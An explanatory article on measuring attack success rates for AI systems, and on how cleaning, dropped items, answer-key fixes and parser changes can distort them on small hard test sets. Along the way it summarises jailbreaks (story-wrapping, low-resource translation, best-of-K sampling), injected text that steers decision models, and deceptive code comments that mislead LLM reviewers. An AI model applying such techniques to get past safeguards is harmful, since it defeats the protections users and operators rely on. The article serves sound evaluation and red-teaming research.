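# Telling real adversarial failures from data-cleaning effects in attack success rates on small, hard test sets

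## What an attack success rate counts, and why cleaning can distort it

An attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases on which a deliberate manipulation, called an attack, makes an AI system fail. The attack might be a small change to the pixels of a photograph, a misleading sentence in a document that a model has to classify, or a rewording that leads a chatbot to answer a request it would normally refuse. Researchers use the ASR to compare attacks, rank models by how well they resist them, and check whether a defence works. In the simplest design, the experimenter runs the system on a set of inputs, applies the attack, runs the system again and counts the failures. The count becomes hard to interpret when the inputs have also changed in some other way between the two runs, which happens easily because the software that applies an attack may also clean the data.

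Suppose a team tests a language model on 40 exam questions, picked because models tend to get them wrong, and the model answers 18 correctly. A script then rewrites each question, repairing garbled wording and inserting a distracting sentence that has no bearing on the answer. The model gets 19 of the new versions right, but 5 of the original 18 correct answers are now wrong and 6 answers that were wrong are now right. The totals make the distraction look harmless, and they can't show whether it caused the 5 failures. The rewriting may have caused some of them, and it may also have produced the 6 new correct answers. A few answers may have changed only because the model's answers vary from one run to the next.

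An *item* is one test case, made up of an input and an answer key or another criterion for success. The 40 questions form a *hard subset*, a small part of a test set chosen because models often fail on it. *Cleaning* is any change to the inputs, the list of items, the answer key or the reading of the model's output that is meant to improve data quality rather than cause failure. In the example, repairing the garbled wording is cleaning, and inserting the sentence is the attack. An item that goes from right to wrong between two runs is a *loss*, and one that goes from wrong to right is a *gain*. The *net accuracy change* is gains minus losses, divided by the number of items, which here is (6 − 5)/40, or +2.5 percentage points.

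Real models can gain accuracy on average while losing it on some questions, even when nobody has cleaned the data. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of random pseudo-words in front of benchmark questions and collected 20 answers per question with the added text and 20 without. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, the accuracy of gemini-3.1-flash-lite rose by 2.3 points overall but fell by an average of 17.6 points on the worst-hit tenth of the questions. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same model gained 8.5 points overall and lost 21.5 on the worst-hit tenth. Selecting the worst tenth after seeing the results would exaggerate the losses, because some questions do badly by chance, so both loss figures include a correction for this sampling noise.

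### What goes in the denominator

Much of the confusion about ASR concerns its denominator. The following figures all come from the same two runs on the invented 40-question test.

| Figure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Net accuracy change | (6 − 5)/40 | +2.5 points |
| Failures under attack, over all items | 21/40 | 52.5% |
| Losses, over all items | 5/40 | 12.5% |
| Losses, over initially correct items | 5/18 | 27.8% |

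The 52.5% is one minus the accuracy under attack. It counts as attack successes 16 questions that the model had already got wrong, and a hard subset is designed to contain many such questions. For this reason, evaluations in classification and question answering usually divide by the *initially correct items*, those the model answers correctly before the attack. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) does this for 36 image classifiers, defining ASR as the share of initially correct images that a model misclassifies after the attack alters them.

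The convention is common but not universal. The guide *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to force a machine learning system into errors. A footnote adds that papers often require the system to have classified the original input correctly, while some accept any input on which the answer changes. Under the looser rule, the 6 gains in the example would count as successes for the attack, which makes no sense if the question is whether the attack does harm.

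Authors sometimes report accuracy under attack and leave the reader to work out the ASR. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) gives the relation between them:

accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − ASR)

The formula holds when the experimenters attack only the items the model initially answered correctly and count the rest as wrong. For the 40 questions, it predicts an accuracy of 0.45 × (1 − 0.278) = 0.325, or 13 correct answers. The model got 19 right because the script altered every question and the model then correctly answered 6 that it had initially missed.

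Counting only "initially correct" items still leaves choices about which items to include. *DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark for models that choose among fixed answers, starts with the items each model answers correctly, then excludes unsupported tasks and invalid pairs, so two models may have different denominators on the same test set. It also reports the rate at two levels. If an attack produces ten variants of one item and only one works, the item counts as a full success in the sample-level ASR but as one success in ten in the candidate-level ASR. Both rates are legitimate, but a reader who confuses them will badly misjudge the attack.

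*JevBreak* (Birur, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) shows how much these conventions can differ. It tests seven decision models, which return one answer from a fixed menu instead of free text. The attacker appends text to one field of a record to get a wrong answer chosen in advance. The test set has 240 records, and each wrong option on each record is a separate target, which gives 990 record–target pairs. The ASR covers only the pairs whose record the model answered correctly without the attack. Accuracy under attack covers all 240 records, and a record counts as correct only if the model answered it correctly without the attack and the attacker failed with every wrong option.

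JEV 1.14, the most accurate of the seven, got 238 of 240 records correct at baseline. The attack succeeded on 31.6% of the 984 eligible pairs, and accuracy under attack was 0.396. The formula above gives about 0.68, which is too high because an attacker with several targets per record needs only one success to make the record incorrect.

GLiNER2.5, a small classifier in the same test, started from a much lower baseline of 156 correct records. The attack worked on 99.4% of its eligible pairs and no record survived, yet its accuracy fell by only 0.650, which was all it had. The accuracy of gpt-6-luna fell by 0.933, although its ASR was lower at 88.2%. GLiNER2.5 would rank as the third most robust of the seven models by lost accuracy, but it ranks last by ASR. Every model is in a similar position on a hard subset, because low initial accuracy limits how much an attack can reduce it.

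Two other conventions from the same study are worth copying. Birur and colleagues change a record only by appending text to it, so cleaning cannot affect the comparison. They also decide whether an item was initially correct from an unattacked call in the same run, not from a separate baseline measurement. They report that the two methods disagree on a handful of records per model. That many disagreements are tolerable among 240 records, but in a set of 40 they could move the rate by several points.

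A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Jailbreak tests need a different denominator from classification tests because a harmful request has no correct answer for an attack to change, so they count the requests themselves. A *judge*, which may be a person, a rule or another model, decides for each output whether the attack succeeded. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) defines the success rate in classification as the share of originally correct samples whose predicted labels flip, and in jailbreaking as one minus the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. The second formula includes no baseline, so the experimenter has to measure one by sending the same requests without the attack.

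The baseline, which is the success rate of plain requests with no attack, can be well above zero. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested three open-weight models on the same 50 harmful requests, both as plain requests and with eight jailbreaks. On Vicuna-7B, the plain requests succeeded 24% of the time, according to a judge model that scores how specific and convincing a response is. DeepInception, a jailbreak that wraps the request in a layered science-fiction story, reached 32%. The attack therefore added about 8 points, or 4 requests out of 50, and the study did not repeat the full experiment to see whether a gap of that size would recur. Translating the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic scored only 6%, even with four tries per request. On Llama 2-7B, the plain requests scored zero with every judge, so there is no baseline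 to subtract from the raw ASR.

The baseline must also use as many attempts as the attack. Many jailbreak studies use a *best-of-K* rule, which counts an item as broken if any of K attempts succeeds. When Nguyen and colleagues sent each unmodified request to Llama 2-7B 100 times, the baseline success rate rose from zero to 50% with the judge model, and to 100% with a cruder rule that counts any response without a listed refusal phrase. They advise giving unmodified requests the same generation settings and number of responses as the attack, and reporting a single-attempt baseline alongside the result.

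### The observed rate and the quantity behind it

The 27.8% in the example applies to 18 questions, one model and one pair of runs. People usually want to draw a wider conclusion from such a figure, for instance that distractions of this kind make the model less reliable on hard questions in general. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe this inference using a distinction from statistics. The observed rate is an *estimate* of an underlying quantity, the *estimand*, which for an attack is a probability of success.

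Defining the probability that an attack succeeds requires specifying what counts as success, the population of goals the attacker might have, and the attacker's conditions and resources. The test set then stands in for the population of goals, and the actual judge stands in for an ideal one that applies the success criterion without error. A claim that one attack beats another is about two of these underlying probabilities, the estimands, and the measured percentages are only evidence for it.

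Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that are together sufficient for a meaningful comparison of ASRs. *Conceptual coherence* requires that the estimands be quantities that it makes sense to compare. *Measurement validity* requires that each ASR actually measure its estimand. If either condition fails, a larger sample does not fix the problem. For example, comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would be misleading however many patients the trial enrolled.

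Chouldechova and colleagues take their example of incoherence from a published comparison of two jailbreaks, with reported ASRs of 0.89 and 0.31. The experimenters sampled 392 responses per request for the higher-scoring jailbreak and had a scoring model pick the most promising, but they generated only one response per request for the other. If a request has a 1% chance of success on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. The extra tries alone could account for most of the gap. The term "attack success rate" makes such mistaken comparisons more likely, because the figure is usually the share of goals met, not the share of attacks that worked. In their own test, Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses from Llama 2 7B Chat to each of 160 unmodified requests, at a very high randomness setting, and obtained a rate of 0.83.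 The best jailbreak in an earlier study of that model had scored 0.88 with a different judge.

An attack success rate can be invalid because of the test items as well as the judge. In that earlier study, the unmodified requests succeeded 80 to 94% of the time in some categories. When Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests, they found questions such as how to use adult dating apps, which a model can answer without breaking any policy. The high rates came from a poor choice of items and were weak evidence about safety.

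Cleaning can break either condition. If a team compares accuracy on raw questions with accuracy on questions that a script has both cleaned and attacked by adding a distraction, the difference combines the effects of the cleaning and the distraction. Adding more items doesn't separate them. If the script also drops the questions it fails to rewrite, the two runs no longer draw on the same population of questions.

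A rewrite makes the measurement less valid if it changes the correct answer but the answer key isn't updated, because the judge then marks a correct response as a failure. Hard items seem especially prone to this. *RePro* (2026) checked two existing methods for rewriting mathematics problems and found that around 90% of their reference answers were correct at the easiest levels, but only about 75 to 80% at the hardest.

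### Two opposite errors

Net accuracy can hide real failures because gains on some items offset losses on others. When Zimmerli and colleagues inferred the ASR for image classifiers from the drop in accuracy alone, the inferred rate was on average 3.09 points below the true one across 684 combinations of model and attack. The gap arose because some images that a model had first misclassified were classified correctly under attack. Those gains were accidental, and a pipeline designed to improve its inputs can be expected to produce more of them. In *VeRA* (2026), GPT-5's accuracy on the school mathematics test GSM8K was 96.66% before rewriting and 98.56% after rewriting with no attack. A hard subset leaves far more room for gains than GSM8K did, since the model may get most items wrong at the start.

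The opposite error is to count failures that the attack did not cause. Restricting the denominator to initially correct items removes those the model had already failed, but it does not prevent this error. Every remaining item starts out right, so any disturbance, from a clumsy rewrite to randomness in the model's answers, can only raise the count. Authors sometimes write as if the restriction were enough. *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of audio attacks, states that defining ASR this way "ensures that ASR measures genuine attack-induced failures".

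Cleaning a question can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. *EXCISE* (2026) describes a method that cuts distracting sentences out of medical exam questions. When it was run with a Llama model on questions that had no planted distraction, it turned 6.4% of the right answers wrong. If a team cleaned questions this way before attacking them, but used the answers to the uncleaned questions as its baseline, it could report an ASR of around 6% for an attack that did nothing. In *When to Vote, When to Rewrite* (2026), rewriting questions also made some correct answers incorrect, though fewer when short, clear questions were left alone. Chance can also inflate ASR. According to *The Great Pretender* (2026), the ASR of a jailbreak can drop sharply under a stricter threshold for repeated evaluation, because prompts that had passed only by luck no longer count.

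Both errors can occur in the same experiment. In the test of 40 questions, there were five losses despite the gain of 2.5 points, and the ASR of 27.8% may include losses caused by the rewriting rather than the distraction. To separate these two effects, researchers need one run with the cleaning alone and another with a harmless edit in place of the attack. They can set up the first run only if they know every cleaning step in the pipeline.

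## Find every cleaning step and work out what it does to the score

Few cleaning steps are labeled as cleaning in the code. A function that loads the questions may strip odd characters, a wrapper around the model may skip calls that time out, and a new version of the scoring script may accept "B." where the old version accepted only "B". The quickest way to find such steps is to run the whole pipeline with the attack switched off and compare the text that reaches the model, the list of items, the answer key, and the scoring rules with those of the original test set. Any remaining differences come from cleaning. This is hard to do when a single instruction tells a rewriting model to both repair and attack a question, as the script in the 40-question example did. The team then has to split the instruction before it can tell what either part does.

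### Rewriting the inputs

Rewriting ranges from fixing line breaks to having a language model rephrase every question. If the baseline uses the raw questions, rewriting raises the ASR when it turns correct answers into wrong ones. It can also lower the ASR, because the model may still answer a clearly worded question correctly under an attack that would have made it fail on a garbled one. If the baseline uses the cleaned questions, the denominator includes items the model gets right only after rewriting, so the ASR also depends on how easily the attack breaks those items.

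The GSM8K result in which GPT-5 gained accuracy without any attack comes from a *VeRA* test of whether rewriting removes flawed questions. A language model turns each question into a template with slots, a program that fills the slots with new values, and a second program that calculates the answer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered the 1,319 original questions once and then one new version of each. Gemini's accuracy rose from 97.12% to 98.56%, and the number of questions that both models missed fell from 28 to 10. The researchers treat a question that two strong models both miss as probably flawed in its wording or answer key, so they take the drop as a sign that the new versions are cleaner.

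The probe can't isolate the effect of wording, because the new versions also had new numbers and an answer key computed by code. Some of the 28 questions may have been hard rather than flawed, and with only one response per question, some will have been missed by chance. In the larger *VeRA* test, 16 models answered every question five times. The average gain on GSM8K was only 0.35 points (95% interval −0.9 to +1.6), although 15 of the 16 models did slightly better.

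For a hard subset, though, the 28 questions matter more than the 1,319. If a team built its subset from exactly those 28, the rewriting alone would raise its score. At most 10 were still missed by both models in their new versions, so at least 18 now had a correct answer from at least one model, without any attack or defence. An attack on the rewritten questions could make the models fail several of them, and the total number of correct answers would still rise.

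Badly written questions tend to go with lower scores. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used language models as judges to check multiple-choice questions against 19 rules that teachers follow when writing exams. It sampled up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 benchmarks and tested ten models. Average accuracy was about 75% on questions that broke two or more rules and 83% on the others. This is an association, and the flawed questions may also have harder content. The flags are also rough. On questions labelled by people, the best judge agreed with the human label 82% of the time, while a judge that never reported a flaw would have agreed 74% of the time.

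Repairing flagged questions with a language model can remove some flaws and add others. When Balepur and colleagues tried this on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the share of questions with two or more flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, depending on the model used. But the repairs introduced a new flaw into 56 to 68% of the questions. Moore and Diana (2026), in *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items*, point out that these figures came from automated judges, so they don't establish how experts would rate the repairs. Their review also describes a pilot by Firoozi and colleagues in which a pipeline revised 20 economics questions. Experts found 17 free of flaws, but only 14 still tested the intended content, so the old answer key may no longer fit the other 6.

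#### Rewriters that add information

Gains are much larger when the rewriter has information that the original question leaves out. In *Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context*, Majurski and Matuszek (2026) had language models rewrite questions from a range of test sets, then tested 19 models on the rewritten questions. Accuracy rose by 13 percentage points on average. One set contained chemistry and biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of expert knowledge. Specialists had checked the answers in this set against published literature. On these questions, gpt-5-mini's accuracy rose from 13.9% to 37.2% when a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, rewrote them.

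The rewriter received the original question, the correct answer and a background passage from which another model had removed the answer. It was told to fill in background and spell out unstated assumptions without giving the answer away. A judge model then discarded any rewrite that drifted too far from the original or gave away more of the answer than the original did. The model under test saw only the rewritten question, and its answer was graded against the original human-written key.

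The rewriting in this study added information to the questions. One original question asks what kind of lasers use zinc sulphide crystals, and the new version asks which part of the electromagnetic spectrum such lasers generally operate in, which tells the model what sort of answer to give. Majurski and Matuszek also tested the original questions with the background passage placed in front. The rewritten questions scored about 13 points higher than these on average across all sets, but had no consistent advantage on the Humanity's Last Exam questions. The added information may therefore explain most of the gain on the hardest material. Another concern is that the rewriter had access to the correct answer, and only its instructions and a judge model guarded against a leak. The gain disappeared when the model under test had to rewrite the question itself from the same background before answering.

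A team that finds a rewriting step in its own pipeline should therefore check whether the rewriter has access to the answer key or a worked solution. If it does, the rewriting can make a hard subset far easier, and a 23-point increase would hide a very damaging attack.

#### When cleaning lowers the score

Rewriting problems can also lower accuracy. The *VeRA* pipeline made 60 new versions of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. All 16 models did worse on the new versions, and their average accuracy fell from 84.46% to 70.25%. Experts accepted all 60 versions, so faulty rewrites are an unlikely cause. *VeRA* attributes the drop to familiarity, meaning that the models had seen the original problems, or discussions of them, and did worse on the same calculations with new values. Accuracy fell by 7.08 points on the 2025 problems, which had been in circulation for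 less time, and by only 1.04 points on a set of similarly hard but less widely used problems.

In one case, Gemini 3 Pro solved a problem about colouring the corners of an octagon but failed the version with 12 corners, because it worked through too few cases for the larger shape. Most cleaning scripts don't change the numbers in a problem and would lower scores less. But a team that sent its attack through a rewriter that does change them, and compared the result with the raw problems, would wrongly blame the attack for a loss of about 14 points. The size of the edits does not show how large the loss will be. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average edit measured 0.28 for AIME 2024 and 0.30 for AIME 2025, but AIME 2024 lost twice as many points.

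Cleaning can also remove text that the model was using. Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, tested whether deceptive comments in program code stop language models from noticing security flaws, and tried deleting all comments as a defence. Compared with leaving the deceptive comments in place, deletion lowered the share of flaws found from 93.0% to 89.0% for DeepSeek Chat and from 92.0% to 91.0% for Perplexity's Sonar Pro. It raised the share for two stronger models, from 94.0% to 96.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 91.9% to 95.9% for GPT-5.2. Thornton concludes that weaker models depend on context in the comments. Even a deceptive comment may help, since a note telling the reviewer not to report SQL injection also names the flaw to look for.

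The evidence for this is weak. The "weaker models" are mainly DeepSeek Chat, because Thornton did not try the deletion on the three open-source models in the study. Each test ran once, and 4 points is about four samples in 100. Elsewhere in the study, DeepSeek Chat showed the same 4-point gap between code that never had comments and code with deceptive ones. Six samples changed, five in one direction and one in the other, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 22% of the time. The deletion result suggests that a plausible cleaning step may hurt one model and help another, but it is too uncertain to show by how much.

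An edit changes the score by the same amount whether it is meant as cleaning or as an attack. Deleting comments from code counts as cleaning here, but *Automatic Detection of LLM-Generated Code*, by Rahman, Khatoonabadi and colleagues, uses it as an attack. The paper tests whether deleting the comments helps AI-written code escape eight classifiers trained to recognise it. Seven were unaffected or became more accurate, while the eighth dropped from 0.808 to 0.490 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5.

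If the log holds the exact text sent to the model, anyone can detect rewriting by comparing that text with the source file, which isn't possible with a log of only item numbers and marks. The log should also include the rewriter's instructions and inputs and the number of attempts per item, because a pipeline that retries until a check passes is selecting among rewrites.

### Dropping items

Pipelines drop duplicates, questions that someone judges ambiguous, and cases that a program can't process. Each dropped item leaves the denominator, and also the numerator if it was a failure, so the ASR changes whenever the dropped items fail at a different rate from the ones that remain. For example, if 12 of 40 items fail and three of those failures are the same fragile question repeated, removing the two extra copies leaves 10 failures in 38 and lowers the ASR from 30% to 26.3%.

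Ambiguous items are harder to deal with, because people disagree about which items are ambiguous and often decide late. Suppose a team has 40 eligible items, all answered correctly before the attack, and 12 of them fail under attack. The team reads only the 12 failures, judges 5 of them ambiguous and drops those 5. If it had read all 40 items by the same standard, it would also have found 10 ambiguous items among the passes.

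| Items dropped | Failures / items left | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12/40 | 30% |
| The 5 ambiguous failures | 7/35 | 20% |
| The 10 ambiguous passes | 12/30 | 40% |
| All 15 ambiguous items | 7/25 | 28% |

Even if every decision about what is ambiguous is sound, the rate still ranges from 20% to 40% depending on where the team looked. With *f* failures among *n* items, dropping *a* failures and nothing else gives a rate of (*f* − *a*)/(*n* − *a*), which is lower than *f*/*n* whenever at least one item passed. Looking for bad items only among the failures can therefore lower the rate but never raise it, which makes the system look more robust. Looking only among the passes biases the rate the other way and makes the attack look stronger.

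Dropping all 15 ambiguous items, by contrast, can raise or lower the rate. In the example, they failed a little more often (5 of 15, or 33%) than the clear ones (7 of 25, or 28%), so removing them lowers the rate slightly. If they had failed less often, removing them would have raised it. The 28% is a valid figure for clear questions, and the team should say that it covers only those.

The team should therefore decide exclusions without seeing outcomes and apply them to every run. Reviewers get the original questions and answer keys in random order, without any model outputs, and the team finalizes the list of exclusions before calculating any rate. If a failure first reveals a type of defect, the team can write a criterion for it and have someone who hasn't seen the outcomes check all 40 items against it. If the team removes an item from only the raw run or only the attacked run, the two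 runs will cover different questions.

Automatic filters still need this check. Moore and Diana describe a study by Wu and colleagues of dental exam questions, in which GPT-4 found all 7 duplicates but only 1 of 23 off-topic flaws. A filter like that would remove the duplicates but leave most of the flawed questions. Filters that use a model's mistakes to identify bad items are worse, because they select items directly on the outcome being measured.

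A filter can change how models compare even when it is applied without regard to outcomes. When Balepur and colleagues removed every question with two or more writing flaws, Gemini 2.5 Pro moved from third place among the ten models to first, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from second to fourth. Gemini's accuracy rose from 86.5% to 96.1%. Removing the same number of questions at random raised it to 90.9% on average over 100 draws, probably because the mix of benchmarks had changed. This random-removal control is worth copying, but it covers only part of the problem because, as Moore and Diana note, the questions left after filtering may also differ in content and difficulty.

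Items can also go missing without anyone deciding to drop them. In Thornton's main experiment on commercial models, 417 of 8,766 calls ended in errors, mostly because Perplexity's service was unstable. The comparison for Sonar Pro therefore uses only 75 code samples, while the other four commercial models each have 99 or 100. If calls fail at random, the estimate only becomes less precise. But an attack that makes inputs longer may also cause more timeouts, in which case the missing items are not a random sample.

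It is safest to report how much the missing items could change the score. Suppose 3 of 40 attacked calls return nothing and 12 of the other 37 fail. The failure rate is 32.4% if the 3 are left out, 30% if they all count as passes, and 37.5% if they all count as failures.

Failed rewrites need similar care. For 11 of the 100 less widely used problems in *VeRA*, no rewrite passed the automatic checks within 20 attempts. The pipeline kept the original questions for these problems and marked them as originals, so the set stayed complete and readers could work out how the missing rewrites affected the score. The average change was −1.04 points over all 100 problems, or about −1.2 if all of it came from the 89 with new versions.

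You can find dropped items by comparing item numbers across runs and looking for any that appear in one list but not another. A denominator that changes from one table to the next is also a sign that items were dropped. When the decision to drop an item was made matters as much as the decision itself, so it should be clear from the log whether the exclusion list was written before or after the first scores.

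### Correcting the answer key

Correcting a question's answer key can change the ASR even though the model's answers stay the same. In the earlier test, the model lost 5 of its 18 initially correct answers under attack, an ASR of 27.8%. If 3 keys were wrong and the model had answered those questions correctly both before and under attack, correcting the keys adds the 3 questions to the denominator, and the ASR falls to 5/21, or 23.8%. If the model had instead given the same wrong answers as the keys in both runs, the 3 questions leave the denominator, and the ASR rises to 5/15, or 33.3%.

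Correcting answer keys is subject to the same bias as excluding items if the team starts from the failures. Suppose the team checks the 5 losses and finds one where the key was wrong and the answer under attack was right. The model's original answer must have been wrong, so the item should be removed from both the losses and the initially correct items, giving 4/17, or 23.5%. Removing it from the losses alone gives 4/18, or 22.2%. Both figures may be too low, because nobody has checked the 13 items that survived, and any with wrong keys would still be counted in the denominator. A key review therefore has to cover every item, as a review for ambiguity does.

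Published corrections have moved scores by several points. GoldenSwag and MMLU-Redux are revised versions of the commonsense test HellaSwag and the general knowledge test MMLU, and both include label fixes. Balepur and colleagues found average accuracy of 84% on GoldenSwag against 78% on HellaSwag, and 81% on MMLU-Redux against 79% on MMLU. GoldenSwag also filters out bad questions, so its whole difference from HellaSwag can't be attributed to the label fixes.

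Hard subsets probably have a higher rate of faulty answer keys. The *VeRA* pipeline writes both equivalent and harder versions of problems, and a judge model picks the hardest. For problems based on AMO-Bench, a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems, 54.0% of the hardest picks passed the first expert audit, compared with 63.5% of the general pool of harder versions. Auditing and repairing that pool raised the average accuracy of the 16 models from 42.97% to 44.56%. In a set of 14 problems, repairing 3 didn't change accuracy because no model solved those 3 before or after, so a stable score doesn't show that the answer key was never edited.

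When two models agree on an answer that differs from the key, their agreement is an unreliable sign that the question is defective. Moore and Diana report that when Gérard and colleagues tested this signal on clinical pharmacology questions, it caught 35.3% of the defective questions, and only 54.6% of the questions it flagged were defective. A team that rewrote keys on this basis would leave most of the errors in place and replace some correct keys with wrong ones, always in favour of the answers that models already give. The GSM8K probe also treats a shared miss as a sign of a flawed item, so its results call for caution.

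A repair can create a problem in the answer key. MMLU-Pro made MMLU harder by adding options that a language model wrote as wrong answers. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The keyed answer is "zero", but the added option "does not change" is also correct. If an attack makes the model switch from the first answer to the second, the scoring script will mark the new answer wrong. According to the automated judges in Balepur and colleagues' study, the share of questions with more than one correct option rose from 10% in MMLU to 22% in MMLU-Pro.

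When an answer key is corrected, the logs show a changed mark for the same stored output. The model is not called again, so a record of calls alone won't show the correction. Keeping each version of the key file, with the reason for every change, lets a reader recalculate the rate under the old and new keys.

### Changing how outputs are read

Models usually answer in text, and a program called a parser extracts the answer. Suppose the parser in the 40-question test accepts only a single letter. The distracting sentence makes the model wordier, and in 3 of the 5 losses it gives the right letter inside a full sentence, which the parser marks as wrong. A parser that accepted these answers would reduce the losses to 2 and the ASR from 27.8% to 11.1%. If it also found 2 more correct answers in the raw run, and the model still got those questions right under attack, the rate would be 2/20, or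 10%. Most of the original losses therefore come from a change in the answer's format, not its content. Whether they count as failures depends on what the test is for. The change would break a downstream program that needs a single letter, but a human reader would hardly notice it.

A parser that is too generous can instead give credit for wrong answers. Thornton counted a security flaw as found if the response contained at least one keyword from a list for that flaw, so a model could score by repeating the words of a comment. In an audit of 74 responses, 1 of the 14 that dealt with the more elaborate deceptive comments had scored this way (95% interval, 0 to 20.7%). The keyword check also missed a correct answer, since 1 of 11 responses without a keyword described the flaw correctly in other words. Both samples are small.

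Thornton argues that any bias cancels out because the same keywords apply to the code with and without deceptive comments. That holds for unusual phrasing if it is equally common in both conditions, but not for repetition, since a model can't repeat a comment that isn't there. Some of DeepSeek Chat's drop after the comments were deleted could therefore be a loss of repeated keywords, with no change in how well it reads code. An input-cleaning step and a parser can interact this way even when the parser stays the same between runs.

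In jailbreak tests, the parser often looks only for refusal phrases, as did the cruder of the two rules Nguyen and colleagues applied to plain requests. Its errors mostly raise the ASR, because it counts refusals in unexpected words and empty or garbled responses as successes. Adding phrases to the refusal list lowers the ASR, and if the new phrases come from reading one attack's supposed successes, the ASR falls most for that attack.

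A change to the parser looks the same in the results as a change to the answer key, because in both cases the output stays the same and its mark changes. Only the version history of the two files shows which one changed. It also helps to record how many outputs the parser couldn't read in each run. If that number rises from 1 to 6 under attack, much of the apparent damage may come from formatting. If the team keeps every output in full, it can re-mark all the runs with the final parser without calling the model again.

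## Run the same items raw, cleaned, with a harmless edit and under attack

Once a team has found its cleaning steps, it can measure their effect separately from the attack's by running the same items four times. The *raw* run uses the items unchanged, and the *cleaned* run applies only the cleaning. The *sham* run applies the cleaning and then a harmless edit of about the same size as the attack. The *attacked* run applies the cleaning and then the attack. Suppose the team with the 40 exam questions splits its script into a repair step and an insertion step, and gets these scores:

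| Run | What the model reads | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Original question | 18/40 | 45.0% |
| Cleaned | Repaired question | 25/40 | 62.5% |
| Sham | Repaired question plus a harmless sentence | 24/40 | 60.0% |
| Attacked | Repaired question plus the distracting sentence | 19/40 | 47.5% |

The cleaned run splits the total change into two parts:

attacked − raw = (cleaned − raw) + (attacked − cleaned)

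+2.5 points = +17.5 points − 15 points

The change from raw to cleaned is the *cleaning effect*, and the change from cleaned to attacked is the *adversarial effect*. The model got seven more answers right after the questions were repaired, then six fewer when the distraction was added, so the original comparison, from raw to attacked, showed only a net gain of one.

The identity holds for accuracy because the cleaned score is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. Every run must cover the same items and use the same answer key and parser, so a team that has corrected its key or parser should re-mark all four runs with the final versions. The identity doesn't hold for the ASR, because its denominator depends on which run defines the initially correct items.

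Thornton's study of AI code reviewers shows how easily comparing scores from different items can mislead. The study tested three elaborate kinds of deceptive comment on only the first 30 of its 100 code samples. The models found 2 to 11 percentage points more of the flaws in those 30 samples than in all 100 without comments, so the deceptive comments seemed to help. But the 30 samples were easier. They included no Java, the language in which the models missed the most flaws, and without any comments the commercial models found 98.0% of the flaws in them, against 90.5% in the other 70. When both scores come from the same 30 samples, the deceptive comments make almost no difference.

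### What the sham run adds

Inserting a sentence makes a question longer, shifts other text around and may alter the formatting. Running the model again also gives its answers another chance to vary. The adversarial effect of −15 points includes all of this along with whatever the distraction itself does. The sham run has the same side effects without the distraction, so it splits the 15 points further:

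attacked − cleaned = (sham − cleaned) + (attacked − sham)

−15 points = −2.5 points − 12.5 points

The same comparison works for failure rates. Suppose that of the 25 questions the model answered correctly in the cleaned run, it gets 9 wrong under attack and 4 wrong with the harmless sentence. The ASR is 36%, the sham failure rate is 16%, and the *excess ASR* is the difference, 20 percentage points.

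Hard items often produce failure rates around 16% without any edit, so the harmless sentence may not have caused these failures. If the model has an 80% chance of answering each of the 25 questions correctly, about 5 will fail on a second run of the identical text. The sham and attacked runs use the same 25 questions, so these chance failures cancel out on average when the two runs are compared, but in a set this small they can still leave a difference of several items.

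Adding harmless text can make a model fail surprisingly often. Khan and Akhil P (2026), in *Antares-Smaug*, tested Laya, an open model that reads a text, a question and a list of named options and returns a probability for each option. They applied 81 different edits to 566 items and calculated every rate for each version of the model on the items it had answered correctly when unedited. When they added 100 words of neutral boilerplate after the text, one fine-tuned version got 17% of those items wrong. A team that had measured only an attack of that length would have blamed all the failures on the attack.

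The sham run needs the same success criterion as the attack. In the same study, five commands to choose a particular wrong option succeeded on 24.1% of items for the fine-tuned model. The 17% for boilerplate can't be subtracted from this, because it includes every wrong answer and not just the option the attacker wanted. By the attacker's criterion, adding an unrelated word succeeded on 0.0% of items, so nearly all of the 24.1% is in excess of the sham rate. For a targeted attack, the experimenter therefore has to choose a target option for the sham run too, even though the sham text never mentions it.

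Attack success also depends on position. One injected sentence led the model to choose the attacker's option on 12% of items when placed at the start of the text, 24% in the middle and 30% at the end. If the attack were at the end and the sham at the start, the excess ASR would include this difference.

Formatting can matter even more. In *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025) sent 520 harmful requests to seven open models and switched parts of the prompt on and off separately, including a template that specified how the model should begin its answer. With the template and no attack, a version of Zephyr-7b gave harmful responses to 80.4% of the requests, according to a judge model. Adding an attack that encodes the request raised this to 96.2%. The encoding therefore added about 16 points, but a reader who saw only the final figure could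 attribute all 96 to it. For another version of Zephyr, trained further on preference data, encoding the requests lowered the success rate from 20% to 11.7%.

The same paper has some evidence of run-to-run variation. It reports success rates of 22.1%, 23.1% and 24.2% for Llama 2 with the same system prompt, template and attack in three different comparisons, presumably from separate runs. The highest and lowest rates differ by 11 successes out of 520 requests.

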